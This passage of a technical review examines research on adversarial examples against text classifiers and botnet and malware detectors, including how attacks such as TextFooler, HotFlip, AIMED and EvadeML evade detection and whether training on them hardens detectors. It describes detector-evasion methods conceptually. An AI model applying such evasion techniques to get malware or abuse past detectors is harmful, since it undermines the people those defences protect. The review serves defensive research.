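so GPT-2 learns to predict each token of the text from what comes before it, including the influential tokens and the label.

GPT-2 generates an adversary from the influential tokens and the opposite label. If certain words led the classifier to label a post hateful, GPT-2 has to write a harmless post using them. A classifier that relies mainly on those words is likely to misclassify the new post.

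Gabriel and colleagues' published code includes an example from the inference task, in which the classifier judges how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. In the premise, someone goes to a store for a new phone, has trouble choosing between three colours and picks the grey model. The first stage had selected 12 influential tokens. Some, such as "wanted", "available" and "decided", appear in the premise. "They", "bought" and "deliberate" don't, so they presumably come from the original hypothesis. Two others are fragments of an HTML line-break tag, so influential tokens need not be meaningful.

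In the second stage, GPT-2 receives these tokens, the label "entailment" and the premise, and writes a new hypothesis, such as "The person chose a grey phone" (an invented example). The attack succeeds if people agree that the hypothesis follows from the premise but the classifier disagrees. In one real success, the premise described a band based in Toronto, GPT-2 wrote "Kobo Town is based in Canada", and the classifier got it wrong.

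GPT-2 may write text that doesn't fit the requested label, so people have to label the results. Gabriel and colleagues took 150 examples from each method and had three crowdworkers judge each one. They counted a text as toxic if at least one crowdworker thought it was. They did the same for the two word-swapping attacks, so a swap that reversed a text's meaning didn't count as a success.

### The HotFlip baseline

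Gabriel and colleagues compared their method with TextFooler and a word-level version of HotFlip, a white-box attack. The original version, described in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), was designed to change single characters. For example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the Soweto township made a classifier label the story as science and technology instead of world news.

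HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible swap from a single gradient calculation, whereas TextFooler has to query the classifier about each candidate. It represents each position in the text by a list with one entry for every character or word that could stand there, all zeros except for a 1 at the current choice. Swapping $a$ for $b$ at position $i$ moves the 1, which changes the loss $L$ by approximately

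$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

HotFlip looks for the swaps with the largest estimated effect. When it makes several changes, it keeps a few of the most promising versions at each step.

When replacing whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues added rules to protect the meaning. The old and new words must have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and be the same part of speech, and common function words can't be replaced. Under these rules, the attack fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly. Gabriel and colleagues' version may have had similar limits, which would explain why it did worse than TextFooler despite having access to the classifier's parameters.

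The character version of HotFlip provides early evidence that artificial examples can be useful training data. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a news classifier on texts with swapped characters. Few people would write such texts on purpose, but most can read them. Crowdworkers' accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% when HotFlip had altered the text. The training cut HotFlip's success rate from 98% to 69% and lowered the error rate on unaltered news from 8.3% to 7.7%. Training on random character changes reduced HotFlip's success rate only to 96% and slightly raised the error rate on unaltered news.

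### How often the examples fooled classifiers

For hate speech, the target was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on tweets. The second classifier, which no attack could access, was a BERT model trained on HateXplain, another hate speech dataset. For inference, the target was DeBERTa, a newer model in the same family, trained on MNLI. The second classifier was a BERT model trained on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The last column of the table gives each target's score on an independent test after fine-tuning on the 150 examples.

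| Task and method | Judged natural (%) | Fooled the target (%) | Fooled the second classifier (%) | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate speech** | | | | **HateCheck** |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | – | 55.01 |
| TextFooler | 53 | 69 | 59 | 55.59 |
| HotFlip | 27 | 30 | 55 | 55.92 |
| NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 67 | 30 | 55 | 55.90 |
| NaturalAdversaries, gradients | 73 | 21 | 36 | 56.69 |
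| **Inference** | | | | **SNLI-Hard** |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | – | 76.95 |
| TextFooler | 57 | 57 | 46 | 76.82 |
| HotFlip | 64 | 33 | 38 | 76.98 |
| NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 73 | 31 | 43 | 76.98 |
| NaturalAdversaries, gradients | 89 | 27 | 42 | 76.97 |

With only 150 examples per method, some of these differences could easily be luck. For two independent samples with observed rates $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

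$$(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{150} + \frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{150}}$$

HotFlip's 30% and the gradient version's 21% on hate speech differ by 9 points. The formula gives a margin of 9.8 points, so the true difference could be zero. The next table applies the formula to the most important comparisons.

| Success rates compared | Difference (points) | Margin (points) |
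|---|---|---|
| Hate speech target: TextFooler 69%, LIME version 30% | 39 | 10 |
| Hate speech target: HotFlip 30%, gradient version 21% | 9 | 10 |
| Inference target: TextFooler 57%, LIME version 31% | 26 | 11 |
| Inference target: HotFlip 33%, gradient version 27% | 6 | 10 |
| Second hate speech classifier: TextFooler 59%, LIME version 55% | 4 | 11 |
| Second hate speech classifier: HotFlip 55%, gradient version 36% | 19 | 11 |
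| Second inference classifier: LIME version 43%, HotFlip 38% | 5 | 11 |

These margins are probably slightly too small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this kind of interval on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 examples, 95% intervals for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The HotFlip comparison on hate speech was already borderline, so it's best to treat it as unresolved.

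TextFooler clearly beats both versions of NaturalAdversaries against the original targets. The claim that naturalistic adversaries fool classifiers less often therefore holds here against TextFooler, but the data don't establish it against HotFlip. The evidence on naturalness is firmer for the gradient version, whose ratings exceed those of the better baseline by 20 points on hate speech and 25 on inference, well outside the margins of error. The LIME version's nine-point lead over HotFlip on inference is not well outside those margins.

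Gabriel and colleagues also note that the LIME version did about as well as the artificial attacks against the second classifiers, and five points better than HotFlip on inference. That lead is well within the margin of error, and neither test of transfer is very convincing. The second hate speech classifier got 55% to 59% of the examples wrong for three of the four methods, when random guessing would get about 50% wrong. A classifier that does no better than chance may have learned a different definition of hate speech from the crowdworkers', in which case its errors don't show that it shares the target's weaknesses. The second inference classifier was trained on a different task, with two possible answers instead of three, and Gabriel and colleagues do not explain how they matched its answers to the human labels.

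The results also don't show whether the influential words contributed anything. The classifier may get a newly written text wrong simply because the text comes from an unfamiliar source. Vidgen and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on eleven earlier datasets, including the same collection of tweets, and its F1 scores on DynaHate's four test sets ranged from 45 to 66. A classifier trained only on tweets might well get more than 21% of DynaHate's human-written texts wrong, which would make the generated texts easier than the ones GPT-2 learned from. Testing the target classifier on texts from a GPT-2 model trained without the influential words, or without reversing the label, would have settled this.

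### Fine-tuning on 150 examples

The evidence for the claim about defence is in the last column of the results table. HateCheck (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short texts, 69% of them hateful. It contrasts hateful statements with harmless ones that have similar wording, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". It also includes harmless uses of swear words and replies that quote hate speech to condemn it.

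The score is macro-averaged F1. For each label, F1 combines precision, the share of texts given the label that belong to it, and recall, the share of texts belonging to the label that receive it. The macro average counts both labels equally, even though HateCheck has more than twice as many hateful texts as harmless ones.

Fine-tuning on examples from the gradient version of NaturalAdversaries raised the F1 score by 1.68 points, compared with 0.91 for HotFlip, 0.89 for the LIME version and 0.58 for TextFooler. The gradient version's lead over HotFlip was only 0.77 points, or about 29 texts if F1 moved in step with accuracy. Röttger and colleagues produced most of HateCheck by inserting different groups or slurs into 460 templates, which gave an average of seven or eight texts per template, so a change in how the classifier handles about four templates could account for the whole lead.

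The formula for comparing two rates doesn't apply to F1, and random variation between training runs matters more here. Two runs on the same data can produce different classifiers because the order of the examples and other random choices vary. Gabriel and colleagues report no repeated fine-tuning runs and no error bars for F1. They mention "one training and evaluation run" when describing how they generated the examples. Vidgen and colleagues trained each model five times and found standard deviations between 0.24 and 1.65 F1 points on DynaHate's test sets. They trained on far more data, so the variation after fine-tuning on 150 examples could be larger or smaller. If it is near that range, a lead of 0.77 points from single runs is weak evidence.

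Even after the gain, the classifier was poor. Röttger and colleagues tested a BERT model trained on the same collection of tweets, and its accuracy on hateful and harmless texts implies a macro F1 of about 56. Another of their BERT models, trained on different tweets, was 10 points more accurate on hateful texts and 12 points less accurate on harmless ones, yet its F1 also comes to about 56. Classifiers with nearly the same overall F1 can therefore behave very differently. Gabriel and colleagues give only the overall score, so it's unclear which of the 29 abilities improved. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score on one of their tests shows only that a model lacks that particular weakness.

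Fine-tuning had practically no effect on inference. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) introduced SNLI-Hard. It found that a simple classifier could label 67% of SNLI's test examples correctly without seeing the premise, using only the hypothesis. For instance, people asked to write a contradiction often used words like "nobody" or "no", and the classifier had learned to associate those words with contradictions. SNLI-Hard is the set of test examples that this classifier got wrong. Three leading models of the time scored about 14 to 15 percentage points lower on it than on the full test.

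DeBERTa scored 76.95 on SNLI-Hard before training on the adversarial examples and between 76.82 and 76.98 afterwards. The largest gain, 0.03 points, is about one extra correct answer in 3,300. Neither naturalistic nor artificial examples helped, so only the hate speech results support the claim that one kind is a better defence.

### Other explanations for the gain

Even if the gain on HateCheck is real, the naturalness of the examples is only one possible explanation, and the rest of the table does little to support it. HotFlip's hate speech examples were by far the least natural, at 27%, compared with 67% for the LIME version's and 53% for TextFooler's. Yet they helped as much as the LIME version's and slightly more than TextFooler's.

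The less often a method fooled the classifier, the more its texts helped as training data, with TextFooler's helping least and the gradient version's most. With four single runs, this may be a coincidence. But at a success rate of 21%, only about 32 of the gradient version's 150 texts had fooled the classifier, compared with about 104 of TextFooler's. Most of the best training set was not adversarial, and the classifier may have benefited from seeing ordinary, correctly labelled posts of a kind missing from the tweets it was trained on.

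DynaHate itself could explain why all four sets helped a little. GPT-2 learned to write hate speech examples from DynaHate's first round. Vidgen and colleagues' classifier scored 60% accuracy on HateCheck when trained on the eleven earlier datasets. Adding the first round to its training data raised accuracy to 83.5%, with 91% of hateful and 67% of harmless texts classified correctly. Texts that imitate this round may provide some of the same benefit. TextFooler and HotFlip also started from DynaHate texts.

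Fine-tuning on 150 unaltered DynaHate examples, labelled by people in the same way, would separate these explanations, but Gabriel and colleagues did not report such an experiment. If the unaltered examples also raised the score by 1.7 points, the gain would not require the influential words or GPT-2. A much smaller increase would suggest that the method contributed to the gain.

NaturalAdversaries also generates new texts, while the baselines edit existing ones. New texts may cover a wider range of wording, which could help whether or not they read naturally. The LIME version doesn't fit this explanation well, since it also generates new texts but did no better than HotFlip. Separating the effects of novelty and naturalness would require comparing edited and new texts that people rate as equally natural.

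Yoo and Qi blamed wrong labels for the poor results of training on contextual word swaps. Here, crowdworkers labelled the examples from all four methods, so uncorrected label changes shouldn't have held TextFooler back. But the labelling added work, with 450 judgements needed for each set of 150 examples.

The labels may still be unreliable, because one annotator's objection was enough to label a text toxic. Suppose each of three annotators independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a certain harmless text. The chance that at least one objects is then $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. In practice annotators tend to object to the same texts, so the true figure would be lower. But one of the published successes looks like the result of this rule. Its speaker welcomes a vaccine's popularity but doubts whether it will be good for democracy. The human label was toxic, but many readers would agree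 with the classifier that the text is not.

The crowdworkers also applied a broader definition than HateCheck's. Gabriel and colleagues asked them to count insults, obscene content and inappropriate language, among other things. HateCheck counts only abuse aimed at protected groups, so it labels "You make me sick" as not hateful. Fine-tuning on the crowdworkers' labels may therefore have taught the classifier some answers that HateCheck marks as wrong. This affects all four sets, but not necessarily equally, since some methods may produce more borderline texts.

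### Larger tests of the same idea

No one seems to have replicated the experiment directly, but two later studies test parts of its argument with far more data. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) examined whether cleaning up artificial examples makes them better training data. They ran 25 versions of existing attacks, including TextFooler, to disguise toxic comments as harmless ones, producing 936,742 altered texts. In a sample of these, annotators judged 89% still toxic and 80% natural. Automatic filters for duplicates, grammar, naturalness and toxicity kept 28% of the texts and raised these shares to 94% and 86%.

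They then trained two toxicity detectors on either filtered or unfiltered examples and tested them on filtered ones. For a detector based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 14.6% with filtered examples and to 16.6% with unfiltered ones. For the other, Detoxify, it fell from 54% to about 23% with either set. Performance on ordinary comments dropped slightly less with filtered examples, which had an F1 advantage of 1.2 points for DistilBERT and 0.2 for Detoxify. The two training sets didn't differ much in naturalness, so this isn't a strong test of whether naturalness helps. It does show that training on an imperfect set of artificial examples can protect well against the same kinds of attack.

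The training also had a side effect relevant to the HateCheck result: Detoxify became more likely to label harmless comments toxic, because all the training examples were toxic comments that looked harmless. After training on the filtered set, its error rate on harmless comments that the researchers had altered to look toxic rose from 1.6% to 23%. Adding a balanced number of harmless adversarial examples lowered it to 4%. Training on a set of 150 texts in which a single objection is enough to label a text toxic could have a similar effect.

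Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, came closer to Gabriel and colleagues' question, on the same two tasks. They trained the language model T5 to imitate human-written attacks, then added its output to a BERT classifier's training data. In the simpler version of their method, T5 learns from the human attacks and their labels. The other version adds a small classifier that steers T5 towards text that fits the intended label. This steered version often recombines phrases from human attacks. For example, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from one sentence about the population of Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain Resort.

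The table shows accuracy on three rounds of human attacks from ANLI. The classifier had already trained on ordinary inference data and on attacks from the first round, but on nothing from the later two.

| Added to the training data | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler's edits of round 1 | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack's edits of round 1 | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
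| Steered imitations of ordinary inference data | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Simple imitations of round 1 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Steered imitations of round 1 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

These are averages over three runs, with standard errors below three points, so the gains of roughly 7 to 11 points on the later rounds from imitating human attacks are reliable. TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words much as BAE does, reduced accuracy on the first two rounds and raised it by no more than two points on the third.

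The row for ordinary inference data comes close to the control that Gabriel and colleagues lacked. It uses the same steered generator, but T5 imitates sentences that nobody wrote to fool a classifier. Those texts raised accuracy by about four points on the third round, made no clear difference on the second, and lowered accuracy by ten points on the first. Most of the benefit therefore came from imitating human attackers rather than human writing in general. The same may be true of NaturalAdversaries, since its generator also learned from texts that people wrote to fool classifiers.

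Neither attack success nor correct labels predicted which examples would help. TextFooler's correctly labelled examples fooled the classifier 98% of the time, more than those of either imitation method, yet training on its output made the classifier worse. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method and found that 51% of TextFooler's had the right label, as did 78% of the steered imitations and 39% of the simple ones. The simple imitations improved accuracy on all three rounds, even though 39% is barely better than chance with three possible labels. The researchers call this surprising and offer no firm explanation. It is hard to reconcile with the view that wrong labels are the main problem with adversarial training data.

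The results for hate speech were weaker. Sinha and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Steered imitations raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 on the round they imitated. On each of the two later rounds, they raised it by only about 0.02, which is about the size of the standard errors. Simple imitations didn't help on the later rounds.

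The test favors imitations of human attacks, because people wrote the later rounds under the same crowdsourcing procedure as the first. Sinha and colleagues caution that a classifier trained this way may do worse against other kinds of attack, such as TextFooler, and found that its accuracy on ordinary inference data fell. The method also needs a fair number of human examples. Training T5 on about 1,000 of them still produced output that improved the classifier's accuracy on the later rounds, but with only 100, accuracy on all three rounds was lower than without generated examples.

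## Hardening text, botnet and malware detectors with realistic and unrealistic examples

Realistic adversarial examples can take thousands of times longer to make than unrealistic ones, so developers would save a lot of time if training on unrealistic examples also protected against realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether it does. Training on misspelled text partly protected against synonym swaps. Training on impossible network traffic fully protected against feasible traffic, but training on impossible malware features gave almost no protection against working malware. Their explanation for these differences is only partly convincing. Other malware experiments suggest that the variety of the training examples matters more than whether each one could exist.

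### What realistic examples cost

The table lists the attacks in the study, how Dyrmishi and colleagues classify them and how long each takes to make one example.

| Detector | Attack | What it changes | Classed as | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | Characters in influential words | Unrealistic | 0.15 |
| Text | PWWS | Words, replaced by synonyms | Realistic | 0.57 |
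| Text | TextFooler | Words, replaced by synonyms | Realistic | 0.70 |
| Botnet | PGD | Traffic statistics, in any combination | Unrealistic | 0.12 |
| Botnet | FENCE | Traffic statistics, kept consistent | Realistic | 0.95 |
| Windows malware | PGD | File features, in any combination | Unrealistic | 0.002 |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | File features, within written rules | Unrealistic | 36 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | The program file itself | Realistic | 45.3 |

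The difference in generation time is small for text but very large for malware, because AIMED runs each altered program in a sandbox, an isolated machine where malware can do no harm, to check that it still works. PGD makes 1,500 malware examples in three seconds, while AIMED takes about 19 hours to make the same number. Making one AIMED example for each of the roughly 6,150 malicious files in the training set would take more than three days, and continuous adversarial training would repeat that on every pass. Slow generation matters less to attackers, who needed at most four attempts on average to produce a successful example in these experiments, while a defender needs hundreds or thousands of examples.

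The attacks differ in setup as well as computing time. PGD comes ready-made in standard software libraries, but MoEvA2 needs an expert to write down the rules that valid features obey, and AIMED needs a secure sandbox. Unrealistic attacks can also be slow. MoEvA2 takes nearly as long as AIMED, yet nothing guarantees that a real file could have the features it produces. Building real objects can take even longer. Pierazzi and colleagues needed a few minutes on average to produce each altered Android app.

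### Misspellings as protection against synonym swaps

For the text experiment, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT to classify movie reviews, offensive tweets and news articles. They trained each model for one pass on the ordinary data, then for four passes on adversarial examples alone, with one altered version of every training text in each pass. They used DeepWordBug's misspellings for some models and TextFooler's synonym swaps for others. They then attacked the models with TextFooler and with PWWS, which selects and orders its word replacements based on each word's importance and how much replacing it changes the prediction.

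| Dataset | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | Accuracy under PWWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | None | 83.7 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.4 | 9.3 | 19.6 |
| | TextFooler | 80.5 | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| Tweets | None | 81.0 | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.1 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| | TextFooler | 78.5 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| News | None | 89.6 | 16.1 | 32.4 |
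| | DeepWordBug | 89.8 | 17.3 | 39.9 |
| | TextFooler | 89.9 | 26.1 | 45.7 |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but always less than training on synonyms. PWWS is the fairer test because TextFooler has an advantage when it is used for both training and testing. Misspellings produced 12% to 31% of the gain from synonyms against TextFooler, and 36% to 56% against PWWS. So part of TextFooler's lead came from testing on the training attack, but it kept a clear lead against PWWS.

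PWWS is still similar to TextFooler, since both swap synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not run the reverse test of whether training on synonym swaps protects a model against misspellings. Without it, the results may only mean that training on synonym swaps protects against other synonym swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues had already found that training on character swaps protects against character swaps.

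Training on more misspellings didn't close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the training to 20 passes, which gave the models about four times as many examples. Accuracy under attack fluctuated but never reached the level reached with TextFooler's examples in five passes. Four DeepWordBug examples take about as long to make as one from TextFooler, so misspellings are the less effective training data even when both attacks get the same computing time.

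Clean accuracy fell by four points on tweets after training on misspellings and by three on movie reviews after training on synonyms, though the researchers call the effect negligible. They give one figure per condition, without error bars. Morris and colleagues found large differences between random seeds in a similar experiment on movie reviews, so the smaller gaps in the table are uncertain.

The label "realistic" is also open to question. By Gabriel and colleagues' standard, TextFooler is artificial too, so this experiment compares two artificial attacks. To support their classification, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran successful examples through LanguageTool's spelling correction, which filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's and only 7.3% of TextFooler's. A spell checker would evidently stop most of DeepWordBug's misspellings, but this doesn't show that TextFooler's synonym swaps look natural.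 Dyrmishi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (2024), combines the hardening study with the survey of how people perceive altered texts. Participants put 28% of the texts in a different class from the original and identified 60% as computer-altered. The thesis concludes that existing text attacks are impractical where people read the output, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier chapter's use of synonym swaps as the realistic threat.

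### Impossible traffic as protection against feasible traffic

The botnet experiment gave the opposite result. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained neural networks to detect three botnets (Neris, Rbot and Virut) from traffic statistics. They used continuous adversarial training for ten passes, using examples from either PGD or FENCE.

FENCE uses gradients, as PGD does, but keeps related statistics consistent. It finds the statistic with the largest gradient, changes it, and recalculates every statistic tied to it. A binary search finds a change that stays within the overall limit. All of FENCE's examples met the constraints the researchers checked, and none of PGD's did.

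| Botnet | Adversarial training | AUC on ordinary traffic | Accuracy under FENCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | None | 97.5 | 0 |
| | PGD | 97.3 | 100 |
| | FENCE | 96.6 | 100 |
| Rbot | None | 63.5 | 84.9 |
| | PGD | 63.5 | 100 |
| | FENCE | 59.6 | 100 |
| Virut | None | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| | PGD | 78.8 | 100 |
| | FENCE | 71.9 | 100 |

Training on PGD's examples protected the model against FENCE as well as training on FENCE's own examples did, even though the test attack ran for 100 steps and the training attacks for only five. It also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less. On Virut, AUC fell by about one point after training on PGD's examples and by eight after training on FENCE's. The researchers had modified PGD to stop as soon as it fooled the model, a technique meant to preserve clean accuracy. This may explain part of the difference.

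The perfect scores need some caution because they count only botnet traffic. A detector that labelled everything as botnet traffic would also score 100%. AUC wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. The rate of false alarms after training would, but Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report it. False alarms matter a great deal here, because less than 1% of the training traffic came from botnets. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with, scoring 63.5 where guessing would score 50.

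FENCE is also the least realistic of the attacks that the study calls realistic. It changes feature values in ways meant to map back to real traffic, but the experiment did not send altered traffic over a network.

### Impossible features as protection against working malware

For Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It used 24,222 features of program files, such as which operating system functions a program imports and how often each byte value occurs. The AIMED attack makes up to ten changes to a malicious file, keeps the versions that still work and that the detector rates as less malicious, and repeats the process.

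MoEvA2 searches in a similar way but changes only the features. The researchers gave it rules drawn from the file format and from real examples. For instance, the number of individual imports marked as present can't exceed the total number of imports. They also tested U-MoEvA2, a version without these rules. They ran each attack on the same 1,500 malicious files, added the results to the training data and retrained the forest once.

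| Added to the training data | Examples that met the rules (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AIMED (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 90.60 | 76.25 |
| PGD | 0 | 90.60 | 76.83 |
| U-MoEvA2 | 2 | 90.71 | 75.35 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| AIMED | 100 | 91.20 | 95.24 |

PGD's gain of 0.58 points is about six of the 1,069 test files. Raising the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no visible difference. MoEvA2's result is the most informative, because all its examples satisfied the written rules and still gave no protection. Together with the botnet result, it suggests that following the rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful training data.

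The test may have been unfair to PGD. PGD needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so the researchers ran it on a substitute neural network with similar accuracy. Its changes were tiny, and a change can affect a decision tree's output only if it crosses one of the tree's thresholds. Many of PGD's examples may therefore never have fooled the forest, and so have been little more than copies of malware it already detected. MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients, so this objection applies less to its result.

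AIMED's 95% may overstate how well training on its examples protects the forest. Those examples differed from the originals in the same 266 features every time, so the forest may have learned to recognise AIMED's particular changes. The malware experiment didn't test the forest against an attack that edits files differently, so it can't show whether the forest became harder to fool in general. The botnet experiment has the same limitation. Only the text experiment tested a realistic attack that neither model had trained on.

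### Direction, aggressiveness, coverage and shared features

Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones in the space where the classifier works. They measured direction with cosine similarity. If a realistic attack changes an input's representation by $\delta_r$ and an unrealistic one changes it by $\delta_u$, the similarity is

$$\cos(\delta_r, \delta_u) = \frac{\delta_r \cdot \delta_u}{\lVert \delta_r \rVert \, \lVert \delta_u \rVert}$$

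Again, 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. The researchers also defined "aggressiveness", which measures how far an attack moves the input:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is the straight-line distance, $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ is the adversarial example, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the model correctly assigns to the attacker's target class. If a malicious file is 10 units from the nearest harmless file and the attack moves it by 5, its aggressiveness is 0.5. For text, the researchers measured both quantities in the model's last hidden layer, because sentences have no simple list of features.

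The last column of the table, calculated from the results above, gives the gain from hardening on unrealistic examples as a share of the gain from hardening on realistic ones. Both gains are measured against the realistic attack.

| Attacks compared | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews: DeepWordBug and TextFooler | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
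| Tweets: DeepWordBug and TextFooler | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris: PGD and FENCE | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot: PGD and FENCE | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut: PGD and FENCE | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Malware: PGD and AIMED | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |
| Malware: MoEvA2 and AIMED | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

These measures separate malware from the other two domains, but they don't explain why protection was complete for botnets and partial for text. The directions are about equally similar in both. Aggressiveness is nearly identical for the text attacks, but on the botnet data, Neris and Virut, FENCE moved its examples about four times as far as PGD. Dyrmishi and colleagues call those botnet values similar because the absolute differences are small (0.37 and 0.41). By that standard the text attacks are much closer, so they should have protected better.

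The high similarity for text may also mean little. The last layer of a two-class model mainly separates the classes, so any two attacks that flip a review from positive to negative probably move its representation in about the same direction.

The malware figure for AIMED is fragile too. According to the thesis, the average is 42.26 and the standard deviation is 629.34. A few extreme files could produce these numbers. If about one file in 220 scored 9,400 and the rest scored zero, the average and standard deviation would be roughly the same. The typical AIMED example may therefore have moved much less than the average.

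For text, the researchers therefore add a third explanation, coverage, meaning how widely an attack's examples are spread. On a two-dimensional map of the movie reviews, DeepWordBug's examples form tight clusters, while TextFooler's spread out along the boundary between the classes. When the researchers added up the distances from each attack's examples to their centre, TextFooler's total was 72% higher than DeepWordBug's for positive reviews and twice as high for offensive tweets, but only 6% higher for inoffensive tweets. This total grows with the number of examples as well as their spread, so a more successful attack scores higher even if its examples are no more varied. The botnet maps don't fit this explanation well, because PGD's examples formed separate islands from FENCE's, yet hardening with PGD still gave complete protection.

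The most plausible explanation for the botnet result is that the two attacks changed some of the same features. PGD made small changes to every feature it could, but changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 far more than the rest. FENCE made large changes to only two features, including this one. If the detector relied heavily on that number before adversarial training, training on either attack's examples could have taught it to rely on other features. In the malware experiment, MoEvA2 changed only the features describing byte frequencies, while AIMED also altered many of the imports. Training on MoEvA2's examples would therefore have done little to reduce the forest's reliance on the imports.

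All of this explains the results after the fact. Dyrmishi acknowledges in the thesis that the study used only one model in each domain and left out other measures that gave no meaningful results. With three domains and several measures to choose from, some measures would probably fit by chance. A proper test would change one property at a time, for example by making PGD more aggressive while keeping its direction the same.

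The study's advice on quantity also goes too far. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement at a small scale, they never will. For malware, however, they only added more starting files to a single round of retraining. They didn't attack the retrained forest again and train on the examples that still evaded it.

### Repeated retraining and conserved features

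Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, repeatedly retrained detectors for malicious PDF files and found that unrealistic examples can help against malware. SL2013 and Hidost look at a file's structure, meaning which kinds of object it contains and how they connect. PDFRate looks at content and metadata, such as keywords and file size. The researchers tested PDFRate with its original numerical features and with binary features that record only whether each value is zero.

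Their realistic attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF and uses a sandbox to check that the file remains malicious. Their feature-space attack started from the features of a malicious file, $x_M$, and looked for a feature vector $x$ that minimised

$$f(x) + \lambda \lVert x - x_M \rVert^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the detector's score for maliciousness and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes. In each round they attacked the current detector, added the new examples to the training data and retrained. With EvadeML, SL2013 took ten rounds, and the attack only began to fail noticeably after the sixth. A single round would have made EvadeML's examples look much less useful than they were.

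The feature-space attack can do things that no working malware could, such as deleting the script that causes the harm. To prevent this, Tong and colleagues identified "conserved features", which an attacker can't change on their own without breaking the malicious function. One example is the path /OpenAction/JS, which leads to JavaScript code. They then ran the same attack with one extra condition, where $S$ is the set of conserved features:

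$$x_i = x_{M,i} \quad \text{for all } i \in S$$

Only eight of about 6,000 features needed this protection for SL2013, seven of about 1,000 for Hidost and four of 135 for PDFRate. Ordinary statistics would not have found them. Of the eight features that a simple classifier picked as most useful for SL2013, only three were conserved. Many features that signal malware, such as a missing author name, only show that the attacker was lazy and are easy to change.

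The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to fool the detector.

| Detector | No adversarial training | EvadeML | Feature-space attack | Feature-space attack with conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 96 | 100 | – |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100 | Not needed | 100 | 100 |

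Even training on the unconstrained attack substantially protected the structural detectors and fully protected PDFRate, but at very low false-alarm rates, the detectors trained this way caught fewer ordinary malicious files. Holding the conserved features fixed during the attack reduced this loss and closed most or all of the gap with EvadeML. These features are well under 1% of the total, yet fixing them made unrealistic examples nearly as useful as real files, with much less work than making every example feasible.

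### When the test attack is new

EvadeML was also the test attack, so the detectors trained on it had an advantage. When Tong and colleagues tested five other attacks, the ranking reversed. Against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to add harmless-looking features, the detectors hardened with EvadeML usually failed on every file, while those hardened in feature space with conserved features caught all of them. Another attack hid keywords from PDFRate by writing them as hexadecimal codes. This attack reduced the numerical version hardened with EvadeML to 30%, while both versions hardened with the unconstrained feature-space attack stayed at 100%.

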